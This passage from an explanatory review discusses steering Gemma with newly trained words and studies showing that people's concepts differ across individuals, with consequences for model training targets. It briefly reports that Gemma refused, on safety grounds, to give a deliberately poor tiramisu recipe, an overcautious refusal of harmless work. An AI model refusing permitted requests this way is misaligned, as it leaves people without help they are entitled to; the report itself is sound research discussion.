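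Another new word, meant to elicit variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69% for ten truly random guesses.

The last word stood for what Gemma itself rated as a good response. Gemma scored several of its answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for "extremely" good responses, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, and it rated "extremely not" good ones 3.2. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds; refusals were often among the answers it had scored lowest.

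These tests show that a new word can help people control a model, but not that language models have concepts people lack. Length and variety are familiar human concepts, and the researchers derived Gemma's concept of quality from its quality ratings. A more direct test would train a word for a distinction nobody can describe, then check whether people who practise using the word learn to predict the model's behaviour.

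New words for features could also mislead people. They don't imply that a feature matches a human concept, but they may lead people to believe there is a single thing to name, which is the mistake Weatherby and colleagues warn about.

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that the gap between human and model concepts will probably widen as models surpass people, in reply to the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and may have reflected a pattern that no person had thought of.

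### People do not all have the same concepts

Most studies compare models with an average of many people's judgments. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, warns that averaged ratings hide individual differences, and that researchers have assumed young adults' averages hold for everyone. The human ceiling gives some idea of how much people disagree, but it doesn't distinguish people who hold different views from people who are unsure and might answer differently next time.

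Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, separated the two by asking every question twice. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one of ten animals or one of ten politicians, and gave the same answer both times to 88% of them on average. The researchers then looked for groups of people with similar answers, using a statistical method that allowed for this inconsistency and favoured a small number of groups.

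They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician, with about 90 people answering about each. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group, depending on the animal, and a 13% to 33% chance, depending on the politician. In a second experiment, another 1,000 people answered questions such as whether a seal is graceful, and they fell into similar numbers of groups.

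Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed only 50% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for one of the words. These can't be simple rates of agreement. Even when opinion on a two-way question is evenly split, two random people agree about half the time, so the rate couldn't be as low as 33% with this many people.

The grouping results don't depend on those figures, but people saw each question twice in the same session, and some may have remembered their first answer. That would make their views look more stable, and the groups more numerous, than they are.

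People in different groups may still draw the same category boundaries. Someone who compares animals by kind will judge a penguin to be more like a chicken than a whale, and someone who compares them by habitat may judge the reverse, but both know that a penguin is a bird. Broad categories are probably more widely shared than such judgments. For example, Belgians and Americans organised tools and reptiles in much the same way. However, languages divide some domains, such as colour, quite differently.

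Averaging people's similarity ratings can give researchers a training target that describes nobody. Suppose half the people in a sample rate a penguin's similarity to a chicken at 6 out of 7 and to a whale at 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both averages are 4, so a model trained on them would learn that a penguin is equally similar to both animals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their teacher model on the probability of each answer, which preserves disagreement between people. But this treats every question separately, so it loses the pattern that people who answer one question by habitat tend to answer the next one that way too. Training on each person's answers together would preserve this pattern. Shah and colleagues also recommend testing whether models capture how people differ, and note that studies using models to simulate different people have produced conflicting results.

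*Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts. A model may therefore not need to match an average of human concepts, and a more sensible target might be for it to disagree with individuals no more than they disagree with one another. This standard is more lenient where people disagree more. On cruelty or fairness, a model could meet it while siding with a small minority. Developers would still have to decide whose judgments to follow, which is partly a moral and political choice that more similarity data would not settle.

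Developers may also fail to notice that they are making such a choice. Participants in Marti and colleagues' study typically guessed that about two-thirds of other people would agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. People who write instructions for annotators are probably no better at noticing when others use the same word differently.
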